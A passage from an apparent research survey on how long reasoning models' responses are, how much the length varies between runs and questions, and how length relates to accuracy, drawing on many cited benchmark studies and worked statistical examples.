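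Distilled models may be less consistent than the three commercial ones. In Yuan and colleagues' contest runs, the response lengths of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had an average standard deviation of 9,190 tokens. *TRiMS* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for shortening responses, reports that the same model averages 10,689 tokens on AIME 2024. If the two tests are comparable, the standard deviation is almost as large as the mean.

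That estimate is probably too high for normal use, because Yuan and colleagues used greedy decoding, which may have caused more responses to loop until the token limit. But its direction agrees with what Zhai and colleagues found when they measured redundancy instead of length. They suggest that R1 and its distilled model may solve a problem efficiently on one run and struggle with it on another, whereas QwQ and Qwen3 usually write long traces.

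### Distributions that pool many questions

Some of the widest published distributions combine variation between prompts with variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. One comes from *ServeGen* (2025), which analyzes requests to DeepSeek-R1 on a commercial service. Output lengths roughly followed a power law, in which extremely long responses are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Reasoning traces were on average up to four times as long as the final answers. The requests came from many users with different tasks, so the distribution reflects what people asked as well as how consistently R1 answered.

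Benchmark results can also mix different kinds of variation in response length. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) sorted each model's responses to a whole benchmark by length, then divided the average length of the longest 30% by that of the shortest 30%. FOLIO tests logical reasoning, and MuSiQue requires a model to combine several facts.

| Model | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | MuSiQue |
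|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 5.4 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 7.1 | 6.9 | 7.1 |

Run-to-run variation of the size found in the pricing study would not produce ratios this large. If lengths follow a bell curve with a coefficient of variation of 0.29, the longest 30% are only about twice as long as the shortest 30%. With variation that small, most of the difference would come from the questions. But if the distilled models vary as much between runs as Yuan and colleagues' figure suggests, that variation could account for much more of the difference, and the ratios alone don't show which is the case.

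In the pricing study, Chen, Zhang and colleagues also give figures pooled across questions, which are much larger than those for repeated runs. The cost of a question had a coefficient of variation above 2.0 on several datasets for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and between 0.19 and 0.64 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which they ran without a reasoning trace. If GPT-5.2 had a pooled coefficient of 2.0 on a dataset and varied on each question by the 24% found on AIME, only about 7% of the variance would come from repeated runs of the same question.

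*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) gives the medians and tails of response cost, in US cents, for three newer models. The cost of a response depends mainly on its length. Moon ran the models on the 30 questions of AIME 2026 in July 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 answered each question five times with its effort set to high, and the other two models answered each question once at their default settings.

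| Model | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.8 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 31.7 | 58.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10.5 | 21.6 | 72.7 | 198.9 |

For the two Claude models, the mean response length is about twice the median because a few responses are far longer than the rest. Fable 5's longest response was 19 times its median length, and all 30 of its answers, including that one, were correct. Fable 5 answered each question only once, so we can't tell whether that question always produces such a long response. Sonnet 5 answered each question five times, so its data could separate variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question, but the published percentiles pool all 150 responses.

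Tails like these also make averages less stable. Moon ran Sonnet 5 another 150 times without specifying an effort level. Anthropic documents high effort as the default, so these runs should have been equivalent to the first set, but they averaged 7.0 cents instead of 8.0 (95% interval for the difference: 0.2 to 2.0 cents). Either there is an undocumented difference between the settings or chance alone changed the average by more than a tenth.

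To isolate the spread in length within a question, researchers need to compare responses to the same question. CASTILLO's coefficients and the GSM8K study's normalized lengths do this. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use length groups instead. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, they sample 100 responses per question from reasoning models, including five R1-Distill models, and sort each question's responses into five groups by length, so a response counts as long only if it is long for that question.

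### Responses that run to the token limit

A response stuck in a loop continues until it reaches the token limit set by the researcher, and even one such response can dominate an average. If nine responses to a question have 500 tokens each and the tenth loops until a limit of 15,000, the mean is 1,950 tokens, almost four times the typical length. The looping response also raises the coefficient of variation from zero to 2.2, but the median stays at 500 tokens.

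In this situation, the mean depends on the limit the researcher chooses. The same ten responses would average 1,269 tokens with a limit of 8,192 tokens and 3,727 with a limit of 32,768. Two studies of the same model can therefore report quite different averages even if the model behaves identically in both.

CASTILLO limited responses to 15,000 tokens. Perez-Ramirez and colleagues flagged a combination of prompt and model if any of its ten responses reached that limit, or if the standard deviation of the response lengths was more than twice the mean and at least one response exceeded 8,500 tokens. They flagged 956 combinations, about 0.7% of the total. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters accounted for more than 40% of them, while two of the 13 models had none. Within a model family, the smaller versions were generally flagged more often. The researchers published the flagged cases separately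 from a cleaned dataset so that others can study normal variation without them.

For reasoning models, the limit also cuts off responses that are long but not stuck. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) studies R1-Distill models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters and stops recording at 8,192 tokens. It counts unfinished traces as 8,192 tokens long. These lengths are censored, meaning that the full length is at least 8,192 tokens but otherwise unknown, so the average is too low. Leaving out the unfinished traces would lower it further by removing the longest responses. The median is more reliable, provided that the model finishes more than half of its responses.

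Runaway responses can also be a real part of the spread in response lengths for a single question. In preliminary tests of Sonnet 5, Moon sent the same AIME question several times and got both short wrong answers and responses that reached the limit without answering. Removing the unfinished responses from the data would make the model look more consistent than it is. It makes sense for a study of overthinking to report the share of unfinished responses separately from the spread of the rest.

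### Model size

Bian and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the same five mathematics benchmarks. The 7B model wrote shorter responses on all of them.

| Benchmark | Tokens, 1.5B | Tokens, 7B | Difference | Accuracy, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,619 | 3,683 | −20% | 82.3% | 91.0% |
| Minerva | 6,284 | 4,908 | −22% | 25.7% | 34.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 8,459 | 6,669 | −21% | 61.1% | 79.5% |
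| OlympiadBench | 8,994 | 7,393 | −18% | 41.0% | 54.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,303 | 10,689 | −13% | 29.2% | 51.7% |

Response length depends much more on the benchmark than on the model. Both models' responses are 2.5 to 3 times as long on AIME 2024 as on MATH-500.

The larger model's shorter average doesn't necessarily mean that it solves problems more concisely, because it also fails less often and failed attempts tend to be long. If both models used 3,000 tokens whenever they succeeded and 12,000 whenever they failed, then with the accuracies in the table, the 1.5B model would average 4,593 tokens on MATH-500 and the 7B model 3,810. Both figures are close to the measured averages.

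Comparing only correct responses avoids this problem. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) did this for R1-Distill models with 1.5, 7, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks of adjustable length: adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones, and finding an item in a list. The number of items *n* ranged from 2 to 500, with 100 random problems at each size. Responses could have up to 75,000 tokens, and they counted unfinished reasoning as a wrong answer.

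For each model, they fitted the average length $\lambda$ of correct responses with a power law:

$$\lambda = A\left(\frac{n}{\tilde n}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $\tilde n$ is a typical problem size, *A* is the response length at that size, and $\alpha$ describes how fast response length grows with problem size. The researchers then asked whether *A* changes with the number of parameters *N* in proportion to $N^{\beta}$. A negative $\beta$ would mean that larger models write shorter correct responses.

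On the list task, $\alpha$ was between 0.52 and 0.57, so doubling the list made responses 43% to 48% longer. Going from 2 items to 500 would make responses roughly 18 to 23 times as long. The estimate for $\beta$ was −0.03. At that value, a model with 70 billion parameters would write responses only 11% shorter than one with 1.5 billion. The estimates of $\beta$ on the other tasks were also near zero, slightly positive for brackets and slightly negative for the even-or-odd task. Laber and colleagues conclude that larger models in the family solve harder problems but do not use systematically fewer tokens.

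Model size could still affect response length, however. The 95% interval for $\beta$ on the list task runs from −0.32 to 0.25, so responses at 70 billion parameters could be anywhere from 71% shorter to 2.6 times as long as at 1.5 billion. Five models are too few to pin down a trend, especially when individual models deviated from it by a factor of about 1.5. The 70B model is also based on Llama, while the others are based on Qwen, which divides text into tokens differently. Any consistent effect of size was too small to stand out from these differences.

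When Bian and colleagues sampled many responses to problems of medium difficulty, smaller models tended to produce the shortest correct responses. The 1.5B model's shortest correct responses were shorter than those of the 7B and 14B models. The 1.5B model can therefore give short answers, even though its responses are longer on average.

Results from other tasks and model families are also mixed. *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025) compares models on tasks that require tailoring output to a particular user. Larger reasoning models tended to write less than smaller ones, while larger ordinary models wrote slightly more. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) gives averages over seven benchmarks for three Qwen3 models: 7,619 tokens with 1.7 billion parameters, 8,298 with 8 billion and 7,294 with 32 billion. Training may explain part of that pattern, because Alibaba trained the 32B model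 directly with reinforcement learning and the two smaller ones on a larger model's traces. On the same benchmarks, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 6,272 tokens, 18% fewer than the smallest Qwen3 model, which was about equally accurate.

### Mathematics, code, science and social reasoning

The same paper lists Qwen3-8B's average response length on each benchmark, based on 64 responses per question for AIME and 10 for the others. CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and LongBench v2 contains questions about long documents.

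| Benchmark | Domain | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1,130 | 83.5% |
| LongBench v2 | Long documents | 2,980 | 39.7% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 4,837 | 93.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 7,284 | 55.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | Code | 10,261 | 73.1% |
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 14,191 | 75.5% |
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 17,402 | 68.5% |

Within mathematics, Qwen3-8B writes more on the harder tests, but this pattern doesn't hold across domains. The model gets most LongBench questions wrong but writes fewer than 3,000 tokens on each. It writes about half as much on GPQA as on AIME 2024, although its accuracy on GPQA is 20 points lower. A contest problem requires a long calculation, whereas a question about a document may depend on finding the right passage.

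The seven benchmark averages alone have a coefficient of variation of 67%. A pool of equal numbers of responses from these benchmarks would have at least this much relative spread, even if the model wrote the same number of tokens for every question within a benchmark. A wide distribution over several domains is therefore weak evidence of inconsistency.

The ranking of domains by response length also depends on the model. Dividing a dataset's total cost in the pricing study by the number of questions and the price of an output token gives a rough estimate of the average response length. The estimates are slightly too high because the cost includes the prompts. SimpleQA, in the last column, tests recall of facts.

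| Model | AIME | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7,400 | 3,300 | 3,800 | 1,100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6,300 | 3,700 | 3,200 | 400 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11,900 | 6,500 | 9,200 | 7,100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17,400 | 19,000 | 56,300 | 1,300 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about twice as much for an AIME question as for a programming problem, while Gemini 3 Flash wrote more than three times as much for the programming problem. An average of 56,300 tokens could reflect some runaway responses as well as difficult problems, so the median might be much lower. On SimpleQA, where a model either knows the answer or doesn't, the averages range from 400 to 7,100 tokens across models. One model's results are therefore a poor guide to how much another could shorten its answers in the same domain.

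A token limit makes social reasoning harder to compare. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on stories and conversations in which the reader has to infer what people believe or want. The hardest benchmark, HiToM, includes questions about what one character thinks another character thinks, up to four levels deep. Many of DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses on HiToM clustered at about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and deeper questions were more likely to produce long wrong responses.

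However, Gong and colleagues limited outputs to 2,048 tokens where they could. At four to five characters per token, this limit is about 8,200 to 10,200 characters, almost exactly where the peak lies, so many of these responses may have ended because they reached it. The HiToM results suggest that R1 often needs or uses at least 2,000 tokens for complicated social questions, but the full responses could be much longer. On ToMATO, a benchmark of conversations with at most two levels of belief, R1 made fewer errors, and the lengths of its incorrect responses varied more.

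## Whether longer responses to the same question are more often wrong

A developer can shorten a model's responses without losing accuracy only if the short ones are also right. In most datasets, wrong responses are longer than right ones, but much of this gap comes from differences between questions rather than between responses to the same question.

### How difficulty distorts the comparison

Models tend to write longer responses to hard questions and get them wrong more often. When researchers pool responses to many questions, the wrong ones therefore tend to be longer, even if length is unrelated to correctness on any single question. For example, suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in 95 of 100 responses and a hard one in 20 of 100. Suppose also that it uses 2,000 tokens for every response to the easy question and 10,000 for every response to the hard one, whether or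 not the answer is right. Across both questions, its correct responses would average 3,391 tokens and its wrong ones 9,529.

Pooled comparisons of this kind are common. *Correct, Concise and Complete* reports longer traces for wrong answers on three mathematics datasets. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, found that on MATH, the collection MATH-500 comes from, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 6,521 tokens when it was wrong and 2,907 when it was right.

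Su and colleagues also found that harder questions get longer responses even when all the responses are correct. They compared R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning, and sampled ten responses per question from each. On MATH questions that both models always answered correctly, the distilled model averaged 2,323 tokens. On questions that it always answered correctly but DeepScaleR sometimes missed, which were presumably harder, it averaged 3,126 tokens, about a third more.

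To remove the effect of difficulty, researchers have to compare the lengths of correct and incorrect responses to the same question. They can only do this for questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

### Comparisons within a question

Su and colleagues ranked each question's ten responses from shortest to longest, then calculated accuracy at each rank across all questions. The shortest response was correct on more than 60% of questions for every combination of model and dataset, and on more than 80% for DeepScaleR on both GSM8K and MATH.

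Those percentages don't show that short responses are better than average, since a model that gets most questions right will also get most of them right with its shortest response. Comparing accuracy across responses ranked by length is more informative. The distilled model was most accurate with its second-shortest response on MATH and its fourth-shortest on GSM8K. DeepScaleR was most accurate with its shortest response on MATH and its second-shortest on GSM8K. Accuracy fell toward the longest responses in all four cases. In every case except DeepScaleR on MATH, it was also slightly lower for the shortest responses, so the curve is an inverted U.

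Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*. They sampled 20 responses per question from four larger models and compared the accuracy of the shortest trace, the longest and a random one. Their mathematics questions came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), 30 from each. The table gives accuracy in percent for the shortest, random and longest traces, in that order.

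| Model | Mathematics | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4 / 47.7 / 28.9 | 69.1 / 65.1 / 57.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0 / 55.5 / 37.8 | 64.7 / 62.5 / 57.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 / 68.9 / 56.7 | 64.7 / 63.7 / 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3 / 78.2 / 58.9 | 75.8 / 76.2 / 63.1 |

The longest trace was clearly less accurate than a random one for every model. The shortest trace's advantage over a random one was smaller and less certain. For QwQ-32B, it was two of the 90 mathematics questions, and on AIME 2025 alone the model's shortest traces were less accurate than random ones (66.7% vs. 72.3%). Choosing the shortest trace still saved many tokens. In mathematics, the shortest traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 5,791 tokens, about half the length of a random trace, with no sign of an overall loss in accuracy. Hassid and colleagues use this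 result to justify voting among the shortest traces.

*ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) compared the lengths of right and wrong responses to the same problem. The researchers took 30 problems from each of five mathematics benchmarks, sampled ten responses per problem and kept only the problems with both right and wrong responses. They then calculated the difference between the average lengths of the wrong and right responses to each problem. On average, wrong responses were longer by 5,541 tokens for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 5,910 for the 7B version. The paper also reports that the 7B model's responses average between about 5,000 and 11,400 tokens on four of these benchmarks, so the gap is as large as many whole responses.

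Shrivastava and colleagues, who were developing a method for training models to give shorter responses, examined Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model. On 72% of the AIME 2025 questions that the model answered correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others, longer responses were more likely to be wrong.

If length and correctness were unrelated, the share should be near 50%. But the contest has only 30 questions, so chance could move the share away from 50%. If 25 of them had mixed results, 72% would mean 18 questions, and a fair coin gives at least 18 heads in 25 tosses about 2% of the time. Microsoft had also trained this model with a reward that penalized long correct responses, which may have strengthened the pattern by shortening the correct responses in particular.

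It is also hard to tell from a few samples whether the longer or shorter responses to a single question are more accurate. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 16 responses to each question during training and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. Among questions where the halves differed in accuracy, repeating the comparison with a random four of the 16 responses gave the same result only about 51% of the time. With eight responses, agreement rose to about 74%. An average over many questions can therefore be reliable even though ten responses to one question are often too few to show whether longer or shorter ones are more accurate.

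### Easy, partly solvable and hard questions

Hassid and colleagues divided the questions into thirds by each model's success rate and compared the lengths of right and wrong responses in each third. The table gives the average response lengths for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, in thousands of tokens.

| Third | Mathematics, correct | Mathematics, wrong | GPQA, correct | GPQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
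| Easiest | 4.9 | 13.7 | 3.4 | none |
| Middle | 10.9 | 17.3 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| Hardest | 14.4 | 15.8 | 8.3 | 7.8 |

The gap shrinks as questions get harder, and on the hardest GPQA questions it reverses slightly. Two of the other three models show the same small reversal there, and the remaining model's averages are equal. GPQA questions have four options, so some correct responses to the hardest ones are probably lucky guesses, which need not differ in length from unlucky ones. Questions within each third also vary in difficulty, so this comparison controls for difficulty less strictly than comparing responses to the same question.

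He and colleagues studied the role of difficulty in more detail in September 2026. They sampled 64 responses per question on GSM8K and MATH-500 from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They called a question hard if the model answered it correctly in at most 25% of samples, partially solvable if it did so in more than 25% and up to 75%, and easy above that. To put all questions on one scale, they converted each length *L* to

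$$z = \frac{L - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of that question's correct responses. A response with *z* = 0 is as long as the average correct response, and one with *z* = 2 is two standard deviations longer.

On partially solvable questions, accuracy peaked at or slightly below *z* = 0 and fell on both sides. Accuracy on easy questions was high at nearly every length, with a slight drop among the longest responses, while accuracy on hard questions was low at every length. Small Gemma 4 models and R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed broadly similar patterns, though some were less clear.

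The line for easy questions is flat partly because Qwen3-8B answered 357 of its 425 easy MATH-500 questions correctly in all 64 samples, and accuracy on those questions cannot vary with length. The flat line is also compatible with the large gap in Hassid and colleagues' easiest third, because wrong responses to easy questions can be very long and still be too rare to lower accuracy much at most lengths.

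The flat line is good news for shortening, because it means a model's short responses to easy questions are about as reliable as its longer ones. Length seems to matter for partially solvable questions, but these made up only about 2% to 7% of each benchmark, or between 20 and 82 questions per model, so the inverted U rests on a small sample.

The scale sets the average length of correct responses at *z* = 0, so accuracy will peak near there whenever wrong responses vary more in length than correct ones. The peak therefore does not mean that responses of that length are correct because of their length. Suppose there are equal numbers of correct and wrong responses, both averaging 5,000 tokens, and their lengths follow bell curves with standard deviations of 1,000 for the correct responses and 3,000 for the wrong ones. Accuracy would be 75% at 5,000 tokens and about 5% at both 2,000 and 8,000.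 The drop in accuracy on the short side is still a reason for caution, because on questions that a model only sometimes solves, unusually short responses include a disproportionate number of failures.

### Unfinished responses

A response that reaches the token limit without an answer usually counts as wrong, and it is always among the longest. How researchers treat such responses can create, remove or reverse a relationship between length and correctness. For example, suppose a model gives ten responses to one question. Six are correct and two are wrong, and both groups average 3,000 tokens. The other two reach a limit of 8,192 tokens without finishing.

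| Treatment of the two unfinished responses | Average length, correct | Average length, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong at 8,192 tokens | 3,000 | 5,596 |
| Discard them | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Raise the limit, and both finish correctly at 12,000 tokens | 5,250 | 3,000 |

If the two responses were instead stuck in loops, a higher limit would widen the gap in the first row. Discarding these responses would then hide failures that users would experience.

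Hassid and colleagues limited responses to 32,768 tokens and excluded unfinished ones when they compared short and long traces. Their result therefore can't be due to responses that the limit cut off, which makes it the strongest evidence that long responses are less accurate even when they finish.

Token limits are more likely to have distorted the other comparisons. Su and colleagues used a limit of about 8,000 tokens and acknowledge that it may explain some errors among the longest responses. Yi and colleagues do not report removing unfinished responses. If they used the 16,000-token limit from their main tests, unfinished responses could account for much of the length gap they found. For example, if correct responses and finished wrong ones both averaged 6,000 tokens, a gap of 5,900 tokens would result from 59% of the wrong responses stopping at the limit.

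The same problem affects a May 2026 comparison of models by Zhai and colleagues. They sorted each model's 450 responses to MATH-500 problems by length into ten equal groups. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, for six of the groups and the average length, in words, of the responses in the longest group.

| Model | Shortest | 3rd | 5th | 7th | 9th | Longest | Words, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
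| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 93.3 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 62.2 | 44.4 | 4,525 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.4 | 91.1 | 86.7 | 73.3 | 51.1 | 24.4 | 4,727 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 75.6 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 7,074 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3 | 88.9 | 75.6 | 71.1 | 68.9 | 84.4 | 8,898 |

Accuracy drops sharply in the longest group for R1 and its distilled model, but not for QwQ and Qwen3. Zhai and colleagues take this as support for their view that long traces reflect difficulty in the first two models but are typical of the other two. Qwen3's accuracy falls from 100% in the second group to 68.9% in the ninth before it recovers, so their description of it as essentially flat understates the variation. Each group has only 45 responses, so differences of 10 points between neighboring groups may be due to chance.

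The token limit may also explain the contrast. Zhai and colleagues report a cap of 8,192 tokens for all four models. Mathematical text usually takes well over one token per word, so the longest responses from R1 and the model distilled from it probably ran close to that cap, and many may have ended before giving an answer. The distilled model's accuracy across all ten groups is only 71%, more than 20 points below the figure DeepSeek reports. Qwen3's longest group averages 8,898 words, which would not normally fit into 8,192 tokens, so the cap seems not to have applied to its responses in the same way. Its long responses may have stayed accurate because they could finish.

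These groups also pool 150 problems, so the groups of long responses contain more of the hard problems. Zhai and colleagues partly corrected for this in R1 by keeping only responses no longer than the median for their difficulty level. These were 87.6% accurate, compared with 79.8% for all responses. The pattern therefore still holds after a rough adjustment for difficulty, but problems at the same level still vary in difficulty, and the adjustment doesn't correct for the cap.

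In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) generated 100 traces for each of 60 AIME problems with Qwen3-8B and dropped those above a given number of words. With a limit of 12,000 words, accuracy among the remaining traces rose from 73.2% to 80.6% on AIME 2024 and from 64.5% to 71.7% on AIME 2025. The gain does not show that shorter traces are more often correct on any given problem, because the limit removes more traces from hard problems than from easy ones.

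At 8,000 words, the reported accuracy fell below the starting level, to 71.9% and 54.4%. This drop may not be evidence against very short traces, because the figures cannot simply be the percentage of remaining traces that were correct. Lowering the cutoff from 10,000 to 8,000 words removed 11.3% of the AIME 2024 traces, but under that calculation the correct traces removed would have to equal 14.9% of the total. The averages may instead give every problem equal weight and count a problem with no traces left as a failure. In that case, the drop would reflect problems that had no short traces.

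### Accumulated errors or a struggling model

Two explanations fit the finding that long responses are more often wrong. Length itself may cause errors, because every additional step is another chance to go wrong. Or something may go wrong early, and the model then writes more as it tries to recover.

The first explanation can also produce an inverted U. In a model by Wu and colleagues, the error rate of each step depends on how much of the problem the step has to handle, so using more steps makes each one easier. A simple version with a fixed risk added to every step shows the trade-off. If each of *N* steps fails with probability 1/*N* + 0.01, the chance that all of them succeed is

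$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N} - 0.01\right)^N$$

This gives 24% for 2 steps, 31% for 10 and 13% for 100. With too few steps, each step is too hard, and with too many, the small fixed risk at each step adds up.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that the error rate also rises as a trace gets longer, because the model's attention to its earlier results becomes more diffuse. In their model, the error rate at step *d* is $\varepsilon_0 + \gamma d / L_{\text{eff}}$, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the initial rate and $\gamma / L_{\text{eff}}$ is the increase per step. The chance of *m* steps without an error is then at most

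$$\exp\left(-m\,\varepsilon_0 - \frac{\gamma\, m(m+1)}{2L_{\text{eff}}}\right)$$

If the error rate is initially 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, the chance of making no errors is 77% over 10 steps and 34% over 30. With a constant error rate of 2%, the chance over 30 steps would be 55%. GPT-4o's measured accuracy on puzzles about rearranging items was 78% when the shortest solution took 10 moves and 34% when it took 30.

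The test compares different puzzles, and a puzzle that needs 30 moves is harder than one that needs fewer, so the test does not show that a longer response to the same puzzle is more likely to fail. Guo and colleagues also restrict their claim to tasks in which a model must track an exact state through many operations, and they exclude most grade-school word problems because those need few steps. The formula gives the chance that a trace contains no errors, but a reasoning model can sometimes notice and correct a mistake.

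Evidence for the second explanation comes from what models write in long traces. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively" as signs of backtracking. In mathematics, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's correct traces contained an average of 95 such words, while its wrong traces contained 352. Longer traces have room for more of these words, but wrong traces contained more even among traces of similar length, except for DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics.

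Rezazadeh and Davoodi looked at when backtracking happens. They had Qwen3-8B score each line of its own traces for how strongly the line reversed earlier reasoning, then divided every trace into 20 equal parts. On AIME 2024, 4% to 5% of lines in the last part of correct traces were at least moderate reversals, compared with 21% to 25% in wrong ones. Correct traces often contained reversals too, but the first one typically came earlier, after about 2,000 words instead of 3,000. Many wrong traces end while the model is still reversing its reasoning, which fits a failure to find the solution better than it fits finding a correct solution and then spoiling it with unnecessary checks. But both analyses combine traces from different questions, so some of the difference may again come from how hard the questions are.

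The truncation tests described earlier also suggest that models seldom abandon a correct answer they have securely reached. Guan and colleagues estimated that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B loses 5.0 points on AIME this way, which is probably an overestimate. In Hassid and colleagues' test, the same model's longest traces were 18.5 points less accurate than randomly chosen ones on AIME 2024. The two figures measure different things, but the loss of correct answers seems too small to explain the whole gap. Errors can also accumulate before a model first reaches the right answer.

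A correlation between length and correctness is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right, even when it is measured perfectly on a single question. For example, a model might make attempts of 1,000 tokens each, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt, and stop when it recognizes a success or after eight attempts. Every response shorter than 8,000 tokens would be correct, and half of those that reached 8,000 would be wrong. Yet limiting the model to two attempts would lower its accuracy from 99.6% to 75%, because the long responses are the ones in which it needed more attempts.

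If extra steps caused the errors instead, the same limit could raise accuracy. The cause matters less when choosing among finished responses, because if short responses are usually right, picking one is a good choice whatever made it short. The cause matters much more when training a model to write less or stopping it early, because both change how the model produces its response.

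## Experiments on why lengths grow and vary

A high average length and a wide spread can have different causes. Suppose a model needs 500 tokens to solve an easy question and 400 more for each check of the result. If it always makes four checks, every response has 2,100 tokens. If it instead has an 80% chance of making another check each time, it still averages four checks and 2,100 tokens, but the standard deviation is about 1,800 tokens and one response in five stops after 500. A developer could train this second model on its own short answers, which isn't possible with the first because all its responses are the same length.

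Researchers study average response length by comparing models before and after training. Length also varies between runs of the same model on the same question, and to explain that variation, researchers have to look at what happens within a response. Some studies change a single token or hide part of the text, which can reveal a cause. Others only note which features long responses share.

### Growth on questions the model always solves

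In *Anti-Length Shift* (January 2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues investigated why training lengthens answers to questions that a model can already solve. At the start of training, they sampled a group of responses to each question and kept only the questions for which every response was correct. Every advantage was therefore zero, so GRPO should have learned nothing from these questions.

They then trained the model with GRPO, and its average response length on these questions rose. It also rose when they instead applied supervised fine-tuning to the same base model. In both cases, responses grew longer on held-out test questions as well as on training questions.

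The held-out questions matter because some of the training questions may have started to give a signal later. A model that answers a question correctly 98% of the time has a 52% chance of getting every response right in a group of 32, the size used in the paper's main training runs. A later group could contain a wrong response, and the model would then learn from that question. But the model never trained on the held-out questions, so its responses to them must have grown because of what it learned from other questions.

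Wu and colleagues think the longer responses come from habits learned on hard questions. Hesitating, checking and trying another approach can lead to a correct answer on those questions, so training makes words such as "wait" and "however" more likely. The same network answers the easy questions, so these words become more common in those answers too. Each one tends to start a new stretch of reasoning, where another can appear.

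The evidence for this explanation is a correlation. Wu and colleagues counted about 50 "reasoning words" in responses to test problems the model always solved and to those it solved less than 60% of the time. During reinforcement learning, the word count and response length rose together in both groups, and rose more in the hard one. However, the list includes "then", "therefore" and "some", and any longer text will tend to contain more of these. A count per 1,000 tokens would be more informative. Training without the hard questions would be an even better test, because responses to easy questions should then stop growing if the explanation is right.

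One result does support the idea that habits carry over between easy and hard questions. The paper's training method cuts off extreme outliers only among responses to questions the model always solves, yet it made responses to AIME 2024 problems 25% shorter than the same training without the cuts did.

### What small models learn from long traces

Distillation can also lengthen responses by teaching a small model to imitate reasoning that it can't fully reproduce. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared models fine-tuned on two sets of about 1,000 traces, with shorter traces from Google's Gemini and longer ones from DeepSeek-R1. Models trained on the longer traces gave more wrong answers that rambled and repeated themselves, especially the smallest models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces, repetition accounted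 for more than 60% of wrong answers. One response contained "wait" 577 times and the same paragraph 180 times.

The researchers changed the training data in this experiment, but Gemini's and R1's traces differ in style and quality as well as length. The earlier experiment with blended teachers has a similar limitation, since the blends changed more than length. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that student models learn to ramble from long-winded teachers, but they don't show that trace length alone is responsible.

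In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared student models with their teachers. They sampled 20 responses to each AIME 2024 and 2025 problem at six temperatures and counted a response as looping if a run of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, the student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and its teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4%. At low temperature, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B looped in 76% of responses and the 32B version in 37%.

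A perfect copy of the teacher would loop no more often than the teacher does, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the excess to errors in learning. They explain how such errors could cause loops with a simple case. Suppose the teacher takes the right next step with probability 1 − *p* and goes back to restate something with probability *p*. If the student can't tell the right step from *n* − 1 other plausible ones, the best it can do in training is to give each of them a probability of

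$$\frac{1-p}{n}$$

Going back is easy to learn and keeps its full probability *p*. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, each candidate step has a 14% probability and going back has 30%. The teacher usually moves forward, but a student that always picks the most likely option goes back every time.

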